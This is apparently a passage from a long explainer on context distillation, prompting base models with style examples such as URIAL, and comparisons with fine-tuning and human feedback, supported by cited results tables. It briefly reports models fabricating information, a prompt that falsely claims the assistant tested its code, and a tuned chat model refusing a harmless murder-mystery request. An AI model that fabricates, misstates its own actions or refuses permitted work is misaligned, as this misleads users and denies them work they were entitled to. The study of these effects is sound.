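The team also had contractors ask the models for help with any text-based task they liked. At each turn, two models replied and the contractor picked the more helpful and honest answer. This produced about 6,000 comparisons. The table shows how often contractors chose the 52-billion-weight model with the full prompt.

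| Opponent | Share of comparisons won by the prompted 52B model |
|---|---|
| 200M, full prompt | 84% |
| 800M, full prompt | 75% |
| 3B, full prompt | 66% |
| 13B, full prompt | 55% |
| 52B, prompt with one conversation | 53% |
| 52B, prompt distilled into the weights | 54% |

Askell and colleagues turned the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If one model's score is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is:

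win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the time. From 200 million to 13 billion weights, the score rose by about the same amount with each doubling in size. It then almost levelled off. The researchers don't believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They attribute the levelling off to the raters, who were contractors with only simple instructions and a reason to finish quickly.

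A prompt with one example conversation did nearly as well as the full prompt with 14. Raters preferred the full prompt in 53 per cent of comparisons with the 52B model and 56 per cent with the 13B model, so the other 13 conversations added little that they noticed. The experiment can't show how much the first conversation added, because the team left out models with no prompt, which would rarely have kept to the dialogue format or stopped at the right place.

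### Context distillation

The 14 conversations took up about four fifths of the 8,192 tokens that the models could read at once, and processing them used computing power and memory. Askell and colleagues therefore introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it behaved with it. The training minimises this loss:

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here p₀ is the original model, C is the prompt, X is other text, and p_θ is the new model, which does not see C. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For the next token x, it is:

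D_KL = Σ p₀(x | C) × log( p₀(x | C) / p_θ(x) )

Suppose a user writes that their laptop won't start. With the prompt, the original model gives a probability of 0.6 to "Let's", 0.1 to "Mine" (as in a forum reply from someone with the same problem) and 0.3 to everything else. Without the prompt, the new model starts with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 for the same three options. The divergence, using natural logarithms, is 0.83. If training changes the new model's probabilities to 0.5, 0.15 and 0.35, the divergence falls to 0.02.

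The procedure had three steps:

1. The researchers collected text for X. Half was ordinary pretraining text, and half was questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, with the answers labelled as the assistant's.
2. They put the prompt in front of each piece, ran the 52B model over it, and stored the probabilities of the 50 likeliest tokens at every position. They lumped all other tokens together.
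3. They trained models of every size to match these probabilities without the prompt.

On the paired comparisons, distillation did better than fine-tuning on the 14 conversations, although its advantage shrank a lot when the fine-tuned model also got a short prompt with two conversations. Distillation worked about as well as the prompt in most of the automatic tests. Human raters preferred the prompted model to the distilled one about 53 per cent of the time, which Askell and colleagues consider weak evidence of a small loss from distillation.

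The comparison is cleanest for the 52B model, because the smaller distilled models learned from its predictions and so gained some of its knowledge as well as the effect of the prompt.

### From fixed text to the model's own replies

The 2021 method trains the new model on text it did not write. In use, the model has to continue its own text, including mistakes it was not trained to recover from. Work in 2026 has concentrated on this problem.

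In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) have the student model they are training write a reply without the prompt. A teacher model that sees the prompt gives its probabilities for each position in that reply. The paper also reverses the divergence, to D_KL(student ‖ teacher). The original version mainly penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher, while the reversed one mainly penalises it for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

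In one test they distilled a system prompt for answering medical questions. A system prompt is a standing instruction that goes before the user's message. All the models were instruction-tuned. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No prompt | System prompt | Older distillation | Distillation on own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
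| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |

The distilled models beat the prompt they were meant to imitate, but they were trained on medical questions from the same dataset, so this doesn't show that distillation is better than prompting in general. Ye and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results on mathematics and simple games.

They also found that, like the confused small models of 2021, smaller Qwen3 models became less accurate when their prompts included problem-solving notes written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The smaller models improved when the larger model was given the notes and acted as their teacher.

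Demonstrations can be trained into the weights in the same way. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) give the teacher a different expert answer for every question and ask it to respond in its own way. With these answers, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B rose from 42 to 100 per cent on a tool-use test, though the perfect score is less impressive because each answer was to the very question the teacher had to solve. The student has no such help in the final test, but it still learned more than it did from ordinary fine-tuning on the expert answers and lost less of its other ability. Training the student to copy a fixed set of the teacher's replies, an approach Cao and colleagues used in 2025, gave a smaller improvement.

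How well the method works depends on how well the teacher learns from its prompt. On science questions, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did worse than with ordinary fine-tuning, while the 7-billion version did 4 points better and the 14-billion version 7 points better. Students also learned to write phrases such as "Following the example..." when their prompts contained no example. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly solved this.

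Mistakes in the demonstrations are another risk. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that adding a wrong demonstration to correct ones consistently lowered reasoning models' accuracy, sometimes below their accuracy with no demonstrations. A teacher model prompted this way would pass its errors on to the student.

Other developers distil a written description of the desired behaviour into the model. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work by Maiya and colleagues, who found that characters trained this way held up better against adversarial prompts than system prompts did. Dhoot and colleagues wrote first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse" and distilled them into four Gemma and Qwen models. All four followed the description easily when it was given as a prompt. After distillation, the Gemma models roughly matched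 their prompted teachers, but the Qwen models improved much less. Adding worked examples to the description usually made the result worse. Distillation also had the unintended effect of making all four models more likely to prefer immediate rewards.

The newest version, *RoDeL* (Yan, Mao and colleagues, 2026), stores each document in its own adapter, a small set of extra weights. It uses reinforcement learning to improve both the teacher that writes the adapter and the student that reads it. With a 4-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model, its two variants beat the best earlier method by 3.4 and 9.6 points on the kinds of questions they were trained for.

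Very little of this work uses base models. *Efficient LLM Context Distillation* (Upadhayaya, Osti and colleagues, 2024) distilled 2 to 32 demonstrations into OPT base models with up to 2.7 billion weights, and reports that the students did about as well as the prompted teachers. But with 16 demonstrations, many scores on these yes-or-no tasks were close to 50 per cent and some were below it, so there was often little ability to distil. The 2021 experiment remains the better evidence for base models.

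### Prompted GPT-3 against InstructGPT

The prompt and the teacher model limit how good an assistant a distilled model can be. Laboratories soon found they could go beyond this limit by training on human judgements.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI compared the two approaches in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). To build InstructGPT, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on replies written by about 40 contractors, then trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of different replies, and finally used reinforcement learning to raise the scores the reward model gave to InstructGPT's replies.

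To choose a few-shot prefix for the prompted version of GPT-3, two of the researchers each spent an hour with the model and wrote two candidates. They used the one that earned the highest score from the reward model. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons and to the prompted version in 71 per cent. Those results correspond to Elo leads of about 300 and 155 points, so the prefix closed roughly half the gap. Fine-tuning on the contractors' replies closed more of it, and reinforcement learning added a further gain. Even the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights beat the prompted GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

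The test favoured InstructGPT somewhat, because customers had written most of the requests for earlier InstructGPT models. Ouyang and colleagues got similar results against plain GPT-3 on requests written for GPT-3, but they left the prompted version out of that comparison. An hour is also a short time to search for a good prompt. Still, two people's search produced a prefix that closed half the gap, which is a good result when the alternative took tens of thousands of training examples.

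Fine-tuning does not always beat prompting. *Scaling Language Models* describes a version of Gopher that DeepMind fine-tuned on about 5 billion tokens of web dialogue. When this version and the original had the same dialogue prompt, raters showed no preference between them in 1,400 ratings. The web dialogue probably added little to what pretraining and the prompt already provided, whereas InstructGPT was trained on people's judgments of its replies.

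Anthropic also turned to human feedback. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used the distilled 52B assistant as a baseline and collected people's choices between pairs of replies. Reward models trained on these choices did far better on the 2021 paired comparisons than the distilled assistant. Bai and colleagues argue that human feedback has the greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to formalise. Developers don't have to write these intuitions into a prompt, and they can keep collecting judgements on the model's latest replies.

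Training on feedback, like the prompt, affected small and large models differently. It lowered small models' scores on standard tests, while the 13B and 52B models did better than before without demonstrations and equally well with them. Bai and colleagues concluded that developers have little reason to deploy a model without this kind of tuning.

### Honesty or an imitation of it

Askell and colleagues want a model to be honest about what it can do, but they warn that their own prompting method may produce only "an honest-seeming facade" copied from the training text. For example, an assistant might imply that it can book a flight when it can't.

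Suppose a user asks the prompted model for a seat on a Friday flight to Lisbon. The model has no connection to any airline, but helpful people in its training text include travel agents, so a likely reply is to ask which airport the user wants to leave from. The user could add a fifteenth conversation in which the assistant explains that it can't make bookings. The model would then probably answer correctly. But if someone connected it to a booking system without changing the prompt, it would probably still say it can't make bookings, because its answer depends on the example rather than on its actual abilities.

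A false statement about the assistant can be a useful part of a prompt. In the 2021 coding test, the researchers began the assistant's reply with a claim that it had tested the function itself and knew it was correct, though the model had tested nothing. The large models scored higher with this format and the 14 conversations than without them. The experiment doesn't show whether the claim helped, but it could well have, because code that follows such an assurance is probably correct more often than other code.

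The models scored highest on honesty in the paired comparisons, although Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the models "certainly do fabricate information" in conversation. The comparisons did not detect this problem because the questions rewarded accuracy and humble wording without accounting for what each model had learned.

The objection is manageable for abilities that a user can list, because the prompt can state which tools are connected and the user can keep that statement up to date. Knowledge is harder to handle, because a prompt's author can't list every fact the model knows. Examples of an assistant admitting ignorance may teach the model to do so on certain kinds of question, whether or not it knows the answer.

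Human feedback reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the user's text, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. But Ouyang and colleagues note that they measured truthfulness, not honesty, because they couldn't compare a model's statements with its beliefs. Raters can't see those beliefs either, so they may reward a reply just because it sounds suitably modest.

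## Style text and the comparison with fine-tuning

The prompts of 2021 and 2022 left base models well behind assistants trained on human judgements. In 2023 some researchers argued that a better prompt could close most of the gap, because tuning mainly changes how a model words its answers.

### The argument that tuning mostly teaches style

This idea is called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 after they produced a good assistant by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 examples. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) quote the original version in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users".

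Success with 1,000 examples is indirect evidence. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for direct evidence by comparing the predictions of base models and their tuned versions. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Given a tuned model's answer up to some point, the base model usually ranks the same next token first.
2. Where the two models disagree, the token is mostly a matter of style, such as a greeting, a linking word or a safety warning.
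3. They disagree most at the start of an answer and less as it goes on.
4. The knowledge in the answer therefore comes from pretraining, and tuning mostly adds the style.
5. A prompt that supplies the style should therefore make a base model nearly as good an assistant as tuning does.

Lin and colleagues measured the disagreement by first generating tuned models' answers to 1,000 requests at temperature 0. At each position in an answer, they gave the base model the request and the answer so far, then checked where the tuned model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions.

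Of the tokens produced by the chat version of Llama 2 7B, 77.7 per cent were the base model's first choice and 92.2 per cent were in its top three. The other 7.8 per cent were classed as "shifted". Two other pairs of models gave similar results. Frequently shifted tokens included "However", "cannot", "Here" and "To". By contrast, in one answer about a dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and the animal's weight and length were all first choices of the base model.

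Some of the disagreements are trivial. In an answer about the creators of Superman, either "artists" or "writers" would do after "two American comic book". The tuned model gave "artists" a slightly higher probability than "writers", while the base model gave "writers" the higher probability and ranked "artists" third.

### Why a few words can decide an answer

These counts only weakly support a conclusion about style, because the base model never had to write the answer itself. It only had to predict each token of a good answer, given the tokens the tuned model had already written. If 22.3 per cent of the tokens are not its first choice, and these are evenly spread, a base model writing alone at temperature 0 would diverge from the tuned model's answer at about the fifth token on average, and would write a different text from there. The disagreements cluster near the start, so it would probably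 diverge sooner.

Counting tokens also gives every token the same weight. Suppose someone asks how to break into a neighbour's house. A tuned model might begin with "Sorry" and a base model with "First". Once the answer starts with "Sorry", both models would probably continue with a refusal. If only three of the refusal's 60 tokens are shifted, the two models agree on 95 per cent of it, even though the tuned model would have refused and the base model would have helped.

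*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one changed token affects content rather than style. A customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55. The Llama 2 base model added the three per-dozen prices and answered $203. Chen and colleagues then trained only its output layer, the last step that turns the model's internal state into token scores, to imitate the tuned model. The new answer opened with "To find the total cost", which set the method, and correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894 instead of $694. The tuned model got the total right. Its answer differed from the base model's first choices at 15 tokens, including the 6 in 694, the digit that made the total correct.

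In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team directly tested the effect of a few tokens. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In one version, more than 98 per cent of positions had almost the same token probabilities as in the base model. The team had the base model write solutions to problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, but took the next token from the trained model wherever the two differed strongly. Replacing fewer than 4 per cent of the tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy from 8 to over 25 per cent, which matched the trained model. Replacing about 29 of the trained model's tokens with tokens from the base model removed its advantage, even though most of the replacements looked reasonable to a human reader.

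This experiment trained the model for reasoning, and the same team found that supervised fine-tuning changes far more token positions. It still shows that changing a small share of tokens can have a large effect. It also supports part of the hypothesis, since the trained model's first choice was usually among the base model's top three, even where the two models differed strongly. The base model could produce the better solutions but rarely did so without help.

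Another, simpler explanation for the shrinking disagreement is that the text so far leaves both models fewer plausible next tokens late in an answer, so they are more likely to agree. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that this narrowing tends to occur in both base and tuned models as their output grows, even when the prompt is a string of random characters.

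### The URIAL prompt

These objections don't affect the fifth statement in the argument, because a prompt can be tested on its own. Lin and colleagues wrote a prompt called URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment"). It has 1,011 tokens, which is less than a quarter of the number of words in the 2021 assistant prompt.

URIAL starts with a system text adapted from the one for Llama 2's chat models. The text introduces a list of conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Its instructions are to give helpful, honest, well-structured and engaging answers, and they allow the assistant to refuse some controversial requests. Three example requests with answers follow. One person wants to torture a friend who stole money, one asks how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and one asks about types of renewable energy.

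The answers imitate the style of ChatGPT. An ordinary instruction dataset might answer a question about saving water with "Take shorter showers, fix leaks and collect rainwater." An answer in URIAL's style would look like this:

```
Hello! There are many easy ways to save water at home. Here are a few:

1. Showers: A shorter shower saves both water and energy.
2. Leaks: A dripping tap can waste a lot of water in a year.
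3. Gardens: A barrel under the gutter collects free rainwater.

Small changes like these soon add up. Would you like some tips for the kitchen too?
```

The answer about torture has no list. It expresses sympathy, declines to help, and suggests talking to someone trustworthy or reporting the theft. URIAL therefore shows the model when to refuse as well as what style to use.

### Plain, retrieved and restyled examples

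Lin and colleagues compared URIAL with other prompts on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 scored answers to 800 ordinary requests on five qualities, each from 1 to 5, and ChatGPT scored the safety of answers to 200 malicious requests. The table shows some of the results for Llama 2 7B. The average covers all six qualities.

| Method | Helpfulness | Factual accuracy | Engagement | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
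| No examples | 3.05 | 3.14 | 3.09 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Plain examples | 3.32 | 3.56 | 3.23 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Retrieved examples | 3.98 | 4.00 | 4.02 | 2.17 | 3.72 |
| URIAL, 3 examples | 4.22 | 4.16 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| URIAL, 8 examples | 4.08 | 4.09 | 4.61 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Tuned chat version | 4.10 | 4.26 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 4.47 |

Software retrieved the examples most similar to each request from a set of 800,000 instructions. URIAL's three fixed examples did better and used less compute.

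Safety accounts for much of URIAL's lead over retrieved examples, which shrinks from 0.61 to 0.32 points when the safety score is excluded. That score rose from 1.97 with plain examples to 4.29 with URIAL, but the rise is weak evidence for the effect of style. URIAL also added written rules and an example of a refusal, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects from that of the restyling.

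With stronger base models, URIAL beat the official tuned versions. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL and 4.44 when tuned, and a compressed Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 when tuned. People who compared 100 pairs of answers found the two equally good in most pairs, but preferred Mistral with URIAL in 20.0 per cent of cases and the tuned Mistral in 8.9 per cent. A different set of three examples worked about as well.

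Tuning also made some responses worse. The tuned Mistral answered that Facebook had not changed its company name, while the base model with URIAL gave the new name, Meta. The chat version of Llama 2 70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery because such stories might cause distress.

URIAL's answer to the murder-mystery request also shows that the judge model, GPT-4, could score a repetitive answer too highly. The answer listed ten twists, but the last five differed only in whether the killer had previously been considered a victim, a witness, a suspect, a red herring or a minor character. GPT-4 gave the list 5 out of 5 for every quality, including depth. Scores like these may therefore overstate how much a style prompt improves a model.

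Retrieved examples did better in an earlier experiment. *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) drew its examples from 9,716 requests, each paired with an answer from GPT-3.5. For every new request, software put about nine similar examples in the prompt, with the closest match last. GPT-4 then compared the resulting answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older tuned model from OpenAI.

| Model | Share of comparisons won |
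|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B base, no examples | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 13B base, random examples | 62.9% |
| Llama 2 13B base, retrieved examples | 78.4% |
| Guanaco 13B, fine-tuned on about 9,000 examples | 76.9% |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 84.1% |

Randomly chosen examples produced about three quarters of the gain. This fits the idea that examples mainly show the model how an assistant writes, since all the answers came from one model and had a fairly consistent style. Choosing relevant examples still added 15.5 points. Guanaco's base model was the older Llama 1, so its score doesn't show that prompting with nine examples works as well as fine-tuning on 9,000.

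Retrieval made refusals less predictable. When a user asked for a brutal insult with swearing, both the 13B and the 70B base model refused in some runs and swore at the user in others. Two of the five examples the software ranked most similar contained refusals, and the other three contained normal answers. Han suspects this mixture caused the inconsistency. A fixed prompt at least shows the model the same policy every time.

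### The retest on MT-Bench

Only 8 per cent of Lin and colleagues' requests came from MT-Bench, in which every question has a follow-up. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared nine base models prompted with URIAL against their official tuned versions on all of MT-Bench. They print a version of the prompt that replaces the torture and detective examples with an arithmetic problem and a recipe for deep-fried turkey.

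The tuned version had the higher average in all nine cases. The table gives the scores out of 10 for six of them.

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
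| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat fine-tuning on first answers only with Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had also tested. Their conclusion that prompting rivals tuning when the base model is strong did not hold for newer models. With URIAL, Llama 3 70B even had a lower average score than Llama 2 70B. Better tuning methods may be part of the reason, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the best examples also differ between base models.

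The gap was widest on follow-up questions, where the GPT-4 base model scored 5.04 and the tuned GPT-4 scored 9.03. Lin and colleagues had said that URIAL can handle longer conversations, but they relied on a single example. When the user in that conversation asked for a name for an improved Bloody Mary, seven of the model's ten suggestions contained the words "Bloody Mary".

The type of question also mattered, but its effect differed between models. Llama 3.1 8B with URIAL nearly matched its tuned version on the humanities (9.00 against 9.80) but not on mathematics (3.25 against 6.50), as one would expect if style were easy to prompt and reasoning were not. For GPT-4, the gap was larger on the humanities (5.93 against 9.95) than on mathematics (5.98 against 6.80). These differences are rough because each category had only ten questions.

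### Sampling settings

Part of URIAL's success came from the settings used to choose tokens. Lin and colleagues ran their tests at temperature 0 and gave the base models a repetition penalty. Zhao and colleagues tried similar settings on Mistral 7B v0.2 without any examples. The base model scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL, so the settings alone produced most of what had looked like the effect of the prompt.

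Temperature affected the base model without examples the most. With URIAL, nearly all settings gave similar results, except for a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit. The tuned model did about equally well at all settings.

The difference comes from how many tokens each model considers plausible. Yang and colleagues measured this with the branching factor:

branching factor = exp(average entropy per token)

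A model that always chooses between two equally likely tokens has a branching factor of 2. Base models typically had a branching factor two to five times that of their tuned versions. At the start of an answer, it could be ten times as high, for example 12 compared with 1.2.

Sampling from a wide range of tokens gets riskier as an answer gets longer. Suppose that at every step a base model assigns a total probability of 2 per cent to tokens that would spoil the answer. At a temperature of 1, it has about a 2 per cent chance of writing 200 tokens without choosing one of them. At temperature 0, it chooses such a token only if that token is the most likely one.

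Yang and colleagues also tested Llama models on science and mathematics questions with five worked examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 1, no top-p limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B base | 78.0 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3 70B tuned | 78.5 | 75.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 54.0 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B tuned | 63.0 | 50.5 |

With the cautious settings, the 70B base model did as well as its tuned version, so a poorly chosen temperature could have made it look as if tuning had added knowledge. The smaller tuned model was less robust than the larger one and lost about a fifth of its score. A user comparing a prompted base model with a tuned one should therefore choose good settings for each model separately and test the base model at those settings without the prompt.

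### What the model takes from the examples

Zhao and colleagues tested which components of URIAL matter. The written rules made little difference to the scores of Mistral 7B v0.2. Adding examples raised the score for first answers but lowered it for follow-ups, probably because every example conversation ended after one answer.

They also changed how questions and answers were paired, as Min and colleagues had done with labels. The table gives MT-Bench scores for first answers, with URIAL's three examples and with three more they selected.

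| Content of the prompt | Mistral, 3 examples | Llama 3.1 8B, 3 examples | Mistral, 6 examples | Llama 3.1 8B, 6 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers of the same type | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
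| Random answers of another type | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

With three examples, the answers alone worked almost as well as complete question-answer pairs. This is the best evidence that URIAL works mainly by showing a style. With six examples, the questions mattered more, and removing them lowered Llama's score by 0.83 points.

Pairing answers with the wrong questions was much worse than leaving the questions out. Llama's score fell to 2.13, on a scale that starts at 1, when all six answers were under the wrong questions. Random labels often do little harm in classification, where a wrong label still belongs to the set of possible answers. In a conversation, mismatched pairs show an assistant that ignores the user's question, and the model may continue in the same way. More examples make that pattern clearer, which would explain why six mismatched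 pairs often did more damage than three.

A prompt that helps a base model can also harm a tuned one. URIAL lowered the tuned Mistral's score from 7.92 to 7.58 on first answers and from 7.18 to 6.48 on follow-ups.

### Better examples and more of them

The weakness on follow-up questions comes partly from the examples. When Zhao and colleagues extended URIAL's three conversations to two turns each, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 5.31 to 6.44 on follow-ups, but Mistral 7B v0.2 only from 5.55 to 5.68. The best prompt kept the original examples and added three high-quality two-turn conversations, with a short heading separating the two groups. It brought Llama to 6.71 and Mistral to 6.31, still about a point below their tuned versions. Adding six conversations instead of three gave no further improvement.

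They also searched greedily for better examples, adding one at a time. They tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the one with the highest MT-Bench score, and then looked for a fifth and a sixth among the better candidates. The fourth example raised Llama's score on first answers from 6.95 to 7.61, and the next two raised it to 7.81. Mistral's score rose from 7.00 to 7.52 with the fourth example and then fell slightly.

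These gains are probably overstated because Zhao and colleagues chose the examples using the same questions they reported scores on. They checked the prompts on AlpacaEval 2, where the score is the share of comparisons won against GPT-4 Turbo. Llama improved from 7.3 to 8.6 per cent with one selected example. Mistral got worse with one or two examples and only slightly better with three. The examples selected for Mistral also gave mixed results on two other base models.

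Adding random examples from the same high-quality collection helped at first. Scores for first answers rose up to somewhere between 10 and 30 examples and then levelled off, although Llama's context window could hold more than 200. On AlpacaEval 2, most of the gain came very early:

| Examples | Mistral 7B v0.2, wins | Llama 3.1 8B, wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 11.6% |
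| 10 | 14.9% | 15.1% |
| 50 | 13.8% | 15.5% |

In classification with many labels, a thousand examples can still provide new information. A general assistant prompt seems to have less to convey, because once the model has recognised the style of the answers, another answer in the same style adds little.

### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same data

Comparisons between prompted base models and official tuned models are unequal, because developers tuned the official models on far more data than fits in a prompt. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the same examples for prompting and fine-tuning. They put 3 to 250 examples in the prompt, up to the limit of the context window, and fine-tuned the same base models on 3 to 4,000.

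On first answers, prompting and fine-tuning did almost equally well with Mistral until about 50 examples, after which fine-tuning kept improving. With Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better between 3 and 30 examples. Fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match the best result prompting reached with 20 or 30. A user who has a few dozen good examples and cares about single answers has little reason to fine-tune.

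Follow-up questions gave the opposite result. Adding examples to the prompt lowered the score, eventually below that of the base model with no examples. Fine-tuning on the same single-answer conversations raised the score, and with Mistral it nearly matched the official tuned model. A prompt full of one-turn conversations is evidence that conversations end after one turn, and the prompted model, unlike the fine-tuned one, still has those examples in its context when the second question arrives.

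Data quality affected both methods. Prompting and fine-tuning both did clearly worse, at every size, when the examples came from an older and less carefully made collection.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each method moved Mistral's token probabilities away from those of the base model, using 25 fixed answers. With URIAL, the probabilities differed strongly at the first few tokens and then hardly at all. With fine-tuning, they differed throughout, even after training on only three examples. The prompt seems to act mainly by starting the answer, and the model then continues from the text already written. This fits Lin and colleagues' finding about early tokens, but it also shows that fine-tuning changes the probabilities of later tokens in a way that a style prompt does not. Fine-tuning on three examples did not make Mistral a better assistant than putting three examples in its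 prompt, however, so a larger change in the probabilities is not necessarily an improvement.

### Newer evidence on what tuning adds

Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial by training only the output layer of the base Llama 2 model to copy the chat version. They also tested URIAL. The harm score measures replies to dangerous requests, with 1.00 as the best result.

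| Model | School mathematics | True and informative answers | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% | 3.84 |
| 7B base with URIAL | 4.9% | 41% | 1.29 |
| 7B, new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 1.00 |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 68% | 1.00 |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% | 4.34 |
| 13B base with URIAL | 17.7% | 50% | 1.23 |
| 13B, new output layer | 22.6% | 55% | 1.00 |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 71% | 1.00 |

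The shallow change reproduced the whole improvement in safety on this test, and URIAL came close. On mathematics, the shallow change reproduced a little over half of the improvement, and URIAL reproduced much less with the smaller model. Style therefore seems to account for most of tuning's effect on refusals, but not for its effect on arithmetic. However, the boundary between shallow and deep is debatable. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to count only the output layer as superficial, and they found other small changes that worked much better.

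In another line of work, a small tuned model supplies a few tokens and a large base model writes the rest. In *Nudging* (2024), the small model takes over whenever the base model is unsure of the next token. It writes about 10 per cent of the answer, and the combination matches or sometimes beats the tuned version of the large model, which is 7 to 14 times the size of the small one. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3, using an 8B tuned model to help the 70B base model. The small model helped mostly early in the answer, and its help lowered the base model's branching factor.

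These results are good evidence that the large base model already had the knowledge, since the helper was too small to supply it. They don't show that tuning is unnecessary, because the helper was a tuned model and chose the right words for each request, which a fixed prompt such as URIAL can't do.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the type of training doesn't determine whether it brings out an existing ability or creates a new one. Fine-tuning on very good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more likely, especially if the developers keep the model close to its starting point.

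Vergara-Browne and colleagues try to make the hypothesis precise by asking how much information a model needs to do a task well:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model θ

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or new weights, and its length is the compressed size of all of these. By this definition, the hypothesis is true of a model if short programs are enough for many difficult tasks. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers searched for short ones, which gives an upper limit on the shortest length. They used base models from before mid-training, so the results are more relevant to base models in the strict sense.

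Without adaptation, the base models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent, and one of about 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4 per cent. Prompts such as URIAL gave the best results among the shortest programs. Fine-tuning on a small set of examples did better when programs could be longer, and new weights did best at the largest sizes.

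This supports the hypothesis in the sense that a little information can have a large effect. The definition also addresses the criticism that performance keeps improving with more fine-tuning, because it allows a task to be easy at one level of performance and hard at a higher one. But a short program can make an important change, as the refusal example shows. A program's length also doesn't measure the work of finding it, which may require a large dataset and many attempts.

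Full tuning produced higher scores than any program they found for the base models. With tuning, the best score of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, rose from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent on the mathematics problems and from 49.6 to 70.5 per cent on a test of following instructions. The tuned models also needed hardly any extra information to reach their best scores, whereas SmolLM3's base version had needed a program of about 6 gigabytes on the mathematics problems. The developers had included training data for both tests in the tuning, so part of the improvement may come from practice on those tasks.

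## Keeping a base model in one character

A base model can write as characters other than an assistant, such as a nervous captain keeping a ship's log or a retired nurse giving an interview. The user then has to keep the model from switching to a different character partway through.

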